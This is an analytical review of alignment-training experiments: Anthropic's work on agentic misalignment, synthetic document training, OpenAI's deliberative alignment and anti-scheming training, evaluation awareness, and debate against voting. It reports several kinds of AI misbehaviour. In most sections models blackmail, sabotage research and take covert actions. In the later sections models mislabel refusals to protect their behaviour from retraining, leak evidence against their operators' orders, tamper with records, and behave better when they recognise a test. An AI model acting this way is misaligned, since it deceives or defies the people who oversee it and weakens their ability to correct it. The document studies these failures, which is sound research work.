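3. Safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an agent's position the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AIs.

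Claude Sonnet 4 often sabotaged research in scenarios where the AI was called Claude. It did so considerably more often when the AI had another name, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks lowered misalignment, which is good evidence that safety training wasn't rewarding misalignment. It is harder to rule out a side effect of other training, because the reinforcement learning in these experiments concentrated on harmlessness and couldn't show what large amounts of it on coding or maths would do. Kutasov and colleagues also argue from the success of their remedies, but a remedy can work regardless of what caused the problem.

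### From correct refusals to good advice

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, including one in which an AI could sabotage a rival system to protect its own goals. A language model then filtered the responses, keeping about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had behaved well.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment |
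|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answered under an added ethical instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained after training on the filtered set, even though every transcript in it showed an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the tests. Filtering by scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning the model on synthetic records of tool use made it leak information more often, and removing the harmful actions from the records made no meaningful difference. Models evidently learn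 from more of a transcript than its final action.

Kutasov and colleagues next changed how the model wrote its responses. They added an instruction to the prompt, collected and filtered the responses, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. (Anthropic's short post describes this step as rewriting the responses, while its longer one describes sampling new ones.) Misalignment fell to about 3%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

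Training this close to a test risks raising the score without improving the model's behaviour more generally. Anthropic therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than his staff can. Claude suggests ways to speed up approvals but declines to name a new limit, because people who know the grid should make that decision.

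Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on the advice also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of situations.

Unlike the tests, the advice chats involve no tools and the AI has nothing at stake, but their subject matter is closer to that of the tests. Anthropic generated the chats by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, which was an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The power-grid chat, for example, is about human control of automation. The result shows that a model can apply what it learns from giving advice to its own actions, but the chats were still aimed at the behaviour Anthropic wanted to prevent.

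### Six steps, two ablations

The advice data came from a pipeline with six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it, for example by removing details that no real user would give.
5. Generate a response under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
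6. Show the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to Claude, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Without step 4, misalignment was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, barely below the 22% of a model with no added data, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step.

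This is surprising, because the responses without the rewrite still came from a model with an added ethical instruction. Such an instruction had reduced misalignment from 15% to 3% in the test-like scenarios, but it wasn't enough in the advice data. The two instructions were worded differently, and the test-like dataset was about ten times as large and was also filtered. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy.

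In the notation for interactions, Kutasov and colleagues measured $y(\text{instruction}, \text{rewrite}) = 1\%$ and $y(\text{instruction}) = 19\%$. They don't give results for the rewrite alone or for neither. The rewrite might therefore work just as well on responses generated without the instruction, or it might need the good responses that the instruction produces.

The missing conditions also affect the comparison between the two kinds of data. According to the longer post, the responses to test-like scenarios never went through a final rewrite. Without that rewrite, the advice data did much worse than the test-like scenarios with their instruction, at 19% against 3%. So having the user face the dilemma isn't enough to make a small dataset effective, and the rewrite may account for much of the 28-fold reduction in data. Rewriting the responses to the test-like scenarios in the same way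 would settle whether it does.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash, again with advice data. Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four alignment tests, including a version of Anthropic's agentic one. The team reached a similar view of the rewrite. It considers critique and rewriting the most important stage and recommends saving the most expensive model for it. This judgment comes from weeks of work on such data, though the team says it ran no comprehensive ablations.

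### Reasons, or better answers?

The comparison between 15% and 3% supports half of Anthropic's conclusion. A filter had removed the bad actions from both datasets, so the difference must come from something else in the responses, though not necessarily from the reasons.

Anthropic published a sample from each dataset. In the sample without the added instruction, the AI considers sabotaging a rival and refuses because that would compromise its integrity, so even this response gives a reason. In the sample with the instruction, the AI lists its ethical obligations at greater length, and much of the list repeats the instruction, including its opposition to deception. Training on such responses after deleting the instruction teaches a model to act as if the instruction were always there. The gain might therefore come from the instruction's particular principles rather than from explaining the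 choice. Training on the same transcripts with the actions kept and the explanations cut could test this.

In the advice data, a model rewriting a response with the constitution in view can change even the recommendation, along with the explanation, tone and length, and the ablation removes all of these changes together. As a placebo, the same model could polish each response without seeing the constitution. If misalignment still fell to about 1%, better writing would be enough. If it stayed near 19%, the constitution would matter, and a further version could correct the advice but leave out the reasons for it.

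*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) includes a similar control. Training that rewarded beneficial behaviour improved alignment broadly, but rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations did not. This suggests that the improvement came from what was rewarded rather than from the choice of conversations.

Google DeepMind tested two common ways its synthetic responses opened: validating the user's feelings, and directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. The team removed the examples with each opening in turn and retrained. The models used that opening less often, but they did about as well as before at not endorsing the delusions of a simulated therapy client. The model had learned the openings from those examples, but they didn't explain its performance on that test.

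Some evidence also counts against a strong version of Anthropic's view. Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions with the same rules but different reasons, and changing the reasons mattered less than it should have if the reasons themselves caused most of the effect. Perhaps any sensible reason works, or perhaps a long explanation mainly makes it clearer which rule applies.

### Documents and stories

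If a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover, changing what it learned in pretraining should also help. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document training, in which a base model is trained further on texts that a language model wrote to resemble pretraining material. Some were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the model some ordinary chat training so that it could be tested.

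None of the stories targeted blackmail, but 14 million tokens of them reduced misalignment noticeably. A large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the collection of documents reached 350 million tokens. The 65% is much higher than the earlier 22% because it is a different measure on a model with much less training.

To test the effect of format, Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the answer gives the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Since the content was nearly the same, this is fairly good evidence that the format matters for learning facts.

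The stories are harder to interpret. Adding about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this theme matters but acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. They also compared their first stories with a baseline that skipped the document stage, rather than with a model trained on the same number of unrelated stories.

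Other teams have tried something closer to a placebo control. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. After ordinary chat training, however, even the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one with no added documents.

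OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same collection on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, followed by reasoning training. On chat-based tests, documents about good and bad AIs usually led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as no documents. Documents on the subject may therefore help however the AIs in them behave. On blackmail, though, documents about good AIs worked better. On tests with agents, neither set clearly improved scores. However, OpenAI's documents described AIs in invented scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explained the constitution of the model being trained.

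### Reinforcement learning afterwards

An improvement from documents is of little use if later training erases it. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ordinary |
| 2 | Yes | Ordinary |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality, on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality, on the model's values |

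The better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues go further, writing that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning and that the benefits of their methods add up. The experiment didn't include a version trained on high-quality chat data without the documents, so it can't show how much the documents add to that data. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, which the documents had encouraged, so it was an easy test of whether the documents' effect lasts.

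Anthropic also changed the reinforcement-learning tasks. In the original tasks, a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into helping. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message the same but added more varied and complicated background instructions, along with definitions of tools the model never needed. Scores on the honeypots improved faster when training included some of these modified tasks. They call the effect substantial in their introduction, but describe it as small, though significant, in their results.

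Anthropic added tools and new background instructions to the training at the same time, and some of the instructions described situations where helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. It makes sense that a model would apply its safety training more widely if tools were present during that training, but either change might have produced the whole effect. Two more runs, one with only the tools and one with only the instructions, would separate their effects.

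### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a harsher test of document training. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns jobs to ships' crews. A rulebook called the Charter requires the clerk to give jobs to qualified crews in a fair order, regardless of what the crews cost, whereas a clerk that cares about profit would pick the cheapest crew.

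The researchers trained models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 sample assignments. In the basic version, the Charter's choice was always the cheapest crew, so the samples fitted both motives, following the Charter and minimising cost. In other versions, 164 samples (2%) favoured one motive over the other. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew when the motives conflicted.

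| Fine-tuning samples | No Charter documents | 190 million tokens of Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 37% | 90% |
| 2% favour profit | 5% | 13% |
| 2% favour the Charter | 77% | 92% |

The documents add 53 points when the samples are ambiguous but only 8 when a few favour profit. In the bottom row, without any Charter documents, 164 clear examples raised the rate by 40 points. With the samples that favoured profit, increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 90% to 13%.

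After that drop, the model retained its knowledge of the Charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues had taken a correlation between knowledge of the constitution and good behaviour as a sign that their models had absorbed its content, but in the Charter experiment behaviour got worse without a matching loss of knowledge. Google DeepMind also found that its early models could list the traits it wanted before they reliably showed them.

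The effect of the Charter documents also depends on the type of training that follows. With a Gemma model, they added 34 points when followed by training on supervised examples, but only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without reasoning, on the same ambiguous task.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the worked examples in the documents with the same amount of general description. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full documents had raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%. Without the worked examples, it reached only 37%, so the examples accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. This fits poorly with the idea that reasons matter more than actions. But the Charter is a sorting procedure with several tie-breakers, which is probably easier to learn from examples than an ethical principle is.

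Baines and colleagues ran a further test that is closer to Anthropic's problem. They re-examined published models from a related method, in which a model trains first on documents explaining a written specification, then on matching chats with reasoning. The table shows the models' misalignment on a version of the agentic tests.

| Model | Before | Chats only | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
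| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents greatly reduced misalignment in Qwen 2.5 but made very little difference in Qwen 3, where the chats had already removed most of it. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 themselves and made 2% of the chats contradict the specification, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% even with the documents, compared with 65% without them.

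They also measured the interaction directly by comparing documents alone, chats alone, both and neither, for two traits in six models. Six of the twelve estimates were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Documents sometimes make chat training more effective, but a developer can't count on this with a new model.

### New scenarios, new failures

A perfect score on the blackmail test means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for some other Claude models, because those two had trained on scenarios similar to the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. That result doesn't cover the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic began using in its released models later,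 with Opus 4.5.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new ways models misbehave. In one experiment, Claude models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused, for instance because the task involved mass surveillance. According to the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled as refusals to train that behaviour away. Five recent Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. When the prompt reversed this consequence, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%, so its answers depended on the expected effect on training. A stricter definition of compliance cut the rate of wrong labels to between 7% and 23%, partly because several models declined to give any label.

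In another simulation, Opus 4.5 believed that Anthropic was publishing a misleading safety result. After the company's leaders told it to drop the matter, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders.

These failures don't show that Anthropic's training had no general effect. In a scenario where a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment, the Claude models tampered with records in 0 to 8 of 20 runs each, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank models or predict how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

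However, the Claude failures do resemble the training in that the models gave ethical reasons for going behind their operators' backs. Practice in ethical reasoning could plausibly reduce blackmail for selfish ends and also make a model more willing to act on its own moral judgment. Testing this would require running the new scenarios on two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the advice data.

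### Verdicts

- Gaps in safety training caused the blackmail: **narrowed**, to the finding that harmlessness training wasn't rewarding it. The experiments leave open a side effect of training for other skills.
- Reasons matter more than actions: **narrowed**, to whole responses written with ethical guidance. These beat correct refusals alone, but the experiments don't separate the reasons from the principles, quality or length of the responses.
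- The final rewrite makes the advice data effective: **confirmed**, for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing it raised misalignment from about 1% to 19%.
- Advice transfers better than test-like scenarios: **narrowed**, to advice with the final rewrite.
- Documents and stories produce a lasting reduction in misalignment: **narrowed**, to cases where later training points the same way. The benefit also varies widely between models.
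- Unused tool definitions improve safety training: **narrowed**, to tool definitions combined with more varied background instructions.

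## Deliberative alignment and models that notice they are being tested

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude answer with an added ethical instruction, then deleted the instruction before training on the answers. OpenAI had already built a method around this step. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used the method on o1 and related reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

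In RLHF, a model must infer the developer's rules from labelled examples. Constitutional AI starts from written principles, but by OpenAI's account it uses them only to produce labels, so the trained model never learns their text. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rules and reason about them. But when OpenAI later used the method to reduce deception, the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which alone could have improved their scores.

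### How the rules get into the reasoning

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it adds the relevant rules to the model's background instructions. The model then writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A reward model that can see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites the rules without having them in front of it, so it has to learn what they say.
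5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, and the reward model scores the answers with the rules in view.

In OpenAI's main example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls that the rules prohibit helping with lawbreaking, and refuses.

OpenAI found that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

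### Safety data in one stage, both or neither

In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) trained four models, with safety data in supervised fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, in both or in neither. All four are needed to measure an interaction between the two stages. They conclude that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety correctly, and that reinforcement learning refines this reasoning.

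Removing the safety data from a training stage removes the prompts, the rules and the reasoning about them together. The ablation can therefore show that a stage contributes, but not whether the written rules do. Testing the rules' contribution would require a model trained on equally good answers whose reasoning never cites a rule.

Work on open models offers some indirect evidence. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety gains from fine-tuning alone carried over poorly between model families, and that noisy or mismatched data sometimes made models less safe. Many of these problems came from training one model on another's reasoning. OpenAI trains its models on reasoning written by a model of the same kind, so its fine-tuning stage may not have this weakness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which simple reasoning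 made models about as safe as long reasoning did, so long deliberation may not be necessary.

OpenAI later replaced part of the method in a controlled experiment. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two models with the same design, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. One learned either to comply or to refuse. The other could also give partial, general help, and its reward was

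$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, each from 0 to 1. An answer that clearly breaks the rules has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the second model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. But on that scale a flat refusal scores one point and an answer with suitable alternatives scores three, so it partly measures the style of refusal that the new reward encourages. The swap changed the fine-tuning examples and the reward together, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

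### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, scheming. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The study measured something simpler, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might lie about its work or do badly on a test on purpose.

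The written rules prohibit covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations, share its reasoning with people, and, if it can't comply, refuse and raise the problem openly. The researchers trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations that gave them an incentive to break rules secretly. They then ran 26 evaluations of other kinds of covert action in more than 180 environments that different researchers had built independently.

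| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model mentions that it may be in a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about 30-fold in both models, but on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the two results directly. It doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

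The effect mostly lasted when the researchers gave o4-mini more training in skills such as coding, with covert actions rising only from 0.3% to 0.8%. They also trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the sabotage, although a determined search still found cases. One of the researchers has since said that nearly all of this drop came during fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning removed the last few percent.

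OpenAI credits the rules with helping the models behave well in new situations. The models did quote and apply the rules, but a model can cite a rule that had no influence on its decision. Apollo Research found rare runs in which a model reasoned about the rules and took a covert action anyway, and others in which it took one without considering the rules. Neither organisation's summary of the study describes a control trained in the same situations without these rules. Such a control could use the same rewards and an equally long set of rules about something else. If covert actions fell just as much in the control, practice in those situations would explain the drop.

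### A cause that nobody put in

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes the fall in covert actions harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave worse with real users.

Developers can leave out a dataset, a reward model or a set of rules and train again, but they can't leave out evaluation awareness in the same way because it arises as a side effect of training. It may then change the test score. Removing the training would remove the side effect, along with everything else the model learned.

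Suppose an untrained model acts covertly in 14% of the runs where it doesn't recognise a test and 4% of those where it does (the numbers are invented). If it recognises 10% of tests, its overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 14\% + 0.1 \times 4\% = 13\%$$

If training raises the share of tests the model recognises to 90% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 5%. The model looks much safer, but it behaves as before whenever it doesn't recognise a test.

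The real figures limit how much of the improvement could have come from awareness that the models put into words. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, that explains only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in the covert action rate, or 36%. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or 65%. The true shares are probably much smaller, since most runs had no covert action even before training. The calculation assumes that both rates cover the same runs, and it can't account for awareness that the models never mentioned.

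Awareness of being tested also grows without any anti-scheming training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, and found that mentions of a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Comparing covert actions in the same two checkpoints would be an add-one-in test that adds awareness without rules, though a rough one because the model's other abilities changed too.

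Bharadwaj describes a cleaner comparison between two open models, OLMo 3 32B Think and its successor, OLMo 3.1. They share the same base model and training data, and the only difference is that OLMo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning. The additional training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being in a test.

### Editing the reasoning

The researchers couldn't train o3 without the side effect, so they varied it after training by editing the model's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and let the model continue, and less common when they inserted such remarks. Recognising a test therefore causes o3 to behave better, at least in some runs.

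This establishes the direction of the effect but not how much of the 30-fold drop it explains. Measuring that would require comparing the model before and after anti-scheming training, with awareness held at the same level in both. If covert actions still fell by nearly as much, most of the drop would come from the training rather than from awareness.

Deleting a remark about being tested may also leave the model's recognition intact, because the clues that prompted it are still in the task. Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller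 one 65 points more often. This shows that a model can keep behaving differently in tests after those mentions are removed, but not how common unspoken awareness is in ordinary models, because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently.

Editing can also change a model's behaviour simply by interrupting its reasoning. To control for this, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted either a sentence about evaluation or an unrelated reflective sentence roughly a third of the way through the reasoning of eight open reasoning models. The results were nearly equal in the two conditions, and the sentence about evaluation had almost no effect on questions about safety, alignment, morals and politics.

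But when the sentence came at the start, answers to the political questions shifted by 11 percentage points towards taking no side. Perhaps the models had usually settled on an answer by the later point. The models also rarely misbehaved on the safety and alignment questions to begin with, so awareness had little room to improve their scores.

Other studies have found larger effects. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe the evidence as mixed. They cite an experiment by Aranguri and Bloom in which stated awareness of being tested made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. Differences between models or tests might explain the disagreement, but no study has yet identified the cause.

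### Recognition without words

Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness of being tested inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their probe was a direction in the model's internal activations that separates two kinds of prompt. They found it by subtracting the average activation for prompts mentioning an AI evaluator from the average for prompts mentioning a real user.

In every model, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real chats better than chance at some layer. But its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

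The probe may be detecting something other than awareness, because benchmark questions differ from real chats in format as well as purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that detecting a test, acting on it and being open to outside adjustment are only weakly related. Heidari and colleagues say the study also found that detection largely followed the benchmark's format.

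Spoken awareness is also difficult to measure. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 3, choosing the lower rating when in doubt. By that standard, about 3 to 6% of answers from the fine-tuned OLMo models showed any awareness. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% of the same answers scored above zero. The limits of 36% and 65% for o3 and o4-mini therefore depend on how Apollo Research and OpenAI defined a mention, and a looser definition would raise them.

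### Changing awareness from the inside

Researchers can also steer a model by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations associated with awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a demonstration by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then steered it so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was, so they could check that the steering had worked.

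A blackmail scenario is a less artificial example. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, researchers suppressed 28 internal signals of evaluation awareness, and the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model used blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%, up from none. So awareness had concealed some misbehaviour, but the model still didn't blackmail anyone in the other 167 runs. Suppressing 28 unrelated signals would show whether the disturbance itself contributed to the increase.

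Awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models follow harmful instructions more readily when they treat the situation as having no real consequences. Steering the open model QwQ towards awareness raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 36% to 56%. In another open model, Qwen3, steering away from awareness raised the share from 20% to 42%. A correction for test awareness estimated on one model could therefore make the results for another less accurate.

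A simpler way to add awareness is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt explaining that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all models then mentioned a test more often and showed less bias, with no extra training. But the note might also work as a hint to be careful, in which case it changes more than the model's beliefs about its situation.

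The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a tool for this that simulates realistic deployments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. It also reports that awareness of being tested disappeared when researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. If a safety gain persists after such changes, awareness is less likely to explain it.

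Without methods like these, an evaluation may be impossible to interpret. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, since reading the chain of thought can't reveal awareness that a model doesn't express.

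### Verdicts

- Both training stages contribute to deliberative alignment: **confirmed**, though only in OpenAI's own experiments. In the sabotage experiment, fine-tuning did nearly all the work.
- Reasoning about written rules is what makes the method effective: **narrowed**, to the combination of rules, practice and rewards. The stage ablation doesn't isolate the rules.
- Replacing the choice between complying and refusing with partial help makes models safer: **narrowed**, to requests with unclear intent.
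- Anti-scheming training makes models less deceptive: **narrowed**, to the tested situations. Spoken awareness can't explain the whole drop, but nobody has measured the share due to unspoken awareness.
- Recognising a test makes models behave better: **contested**. It did in o3, had little effect in eight open models, and made QwQ more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

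## Debate among copies of a model compared with a simple vote

Unlike the methods covered so far, which train the model, multi-agent debate usually leaves the model unchanged and uses more computation on each question. Several copies of a model (the agents) answer independently, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported gains over a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Debate before a judge, in which models argue to convince someone else, is a different method.

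In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question and then read each other's answers. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, skips the exchange and picks the most common answer. It works because a model's mistakes tend to differ from each other. If the model gets a sum right on two tries out of five and gives a different wrong number on each of the other three, the right number wins the vote. Debate is supposed to improve on this because an agent might see its mistake when it reads a better solution.

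### Five agents, seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the effects of voting and debate separately, using five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B and then five of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing how a passage continues, and picking the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. Each agent reads all the others' answers in full debate and only some of them in sparse debate. A third version, in which a central agent combines the answers, did much worse.

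The columns without arithmetic average the other six benchmarks.

| Condition | Model calls per question | Qwen, all seven | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all seven | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 72.0% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Vote | 5 | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| Full debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
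| Full debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |

With five agents, $T$ rounds of debate take $5 + 5T$ calls, so removing the exchange from a two-round debate also removes two-thirds of the computation. The vote did at least as well on the full average with a third of the calls. This imbalance strengthens the result, because the extra calls might have explained a win for debate. Choi and colleagues also tried nine versions of debate, and comparing the vote with the best-scoring version gives debate a further slight advantage.

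Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the vote leads the best version of debate by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Qwen's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote got 99 of 100 questions right and full debate got 76. On the other six benchmarks, full debate is 0.2 points ahead on average, but the paper gives full debate's score on formal logic as 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in another. With the lower figure, full debate would be 0.4 points behind. Without arithmetic, the vote still leads by just over two points for Llama, but each of these averages has a standard error of about one point.

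The benchmark closest to alignment work adds very little to this comparison. Qwen had to pick the better of two texts, and it scored between 47% and 51% in every condition, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Choi and colleagues also found that the software that extracts the final answer can reverse the result. On school maths, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with an extractor from earlier work. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of debate's reported advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier for software to read. With the fixed format, a vote also roughly matched debate for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and for GPT-4, on smaller sets of benchmarks.

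### Why an exchange might change nothing on average

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a set of counts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an agent starts with 3 counts for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. It gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 60%. (In the full theory the agent first draws its probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts, but the overall chance is the same.)

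Five such agents answer the question, and each then adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own. If $c$ of the five answers are right, each agent's new belief in the right answer is $(3 + c)/10$.

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

Weighting each new belief by its chance gives an average of exactly 60%, the same as before the exchange. This holds for any starting counts. Let $a$ be the counts for the right answer and $S$ the total, so that the belief is $p = a/S$. An agent that reads $n$ answers, each right with probability $p$, expects $np$ of them to be right. Its expected new belief is

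$$\frac{a + np}{S + n} = \frac{pS + pn}{S + n} = p$$

This process is a martingale, which means its expected next value always equals its current value. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and on average these movements cancel out.

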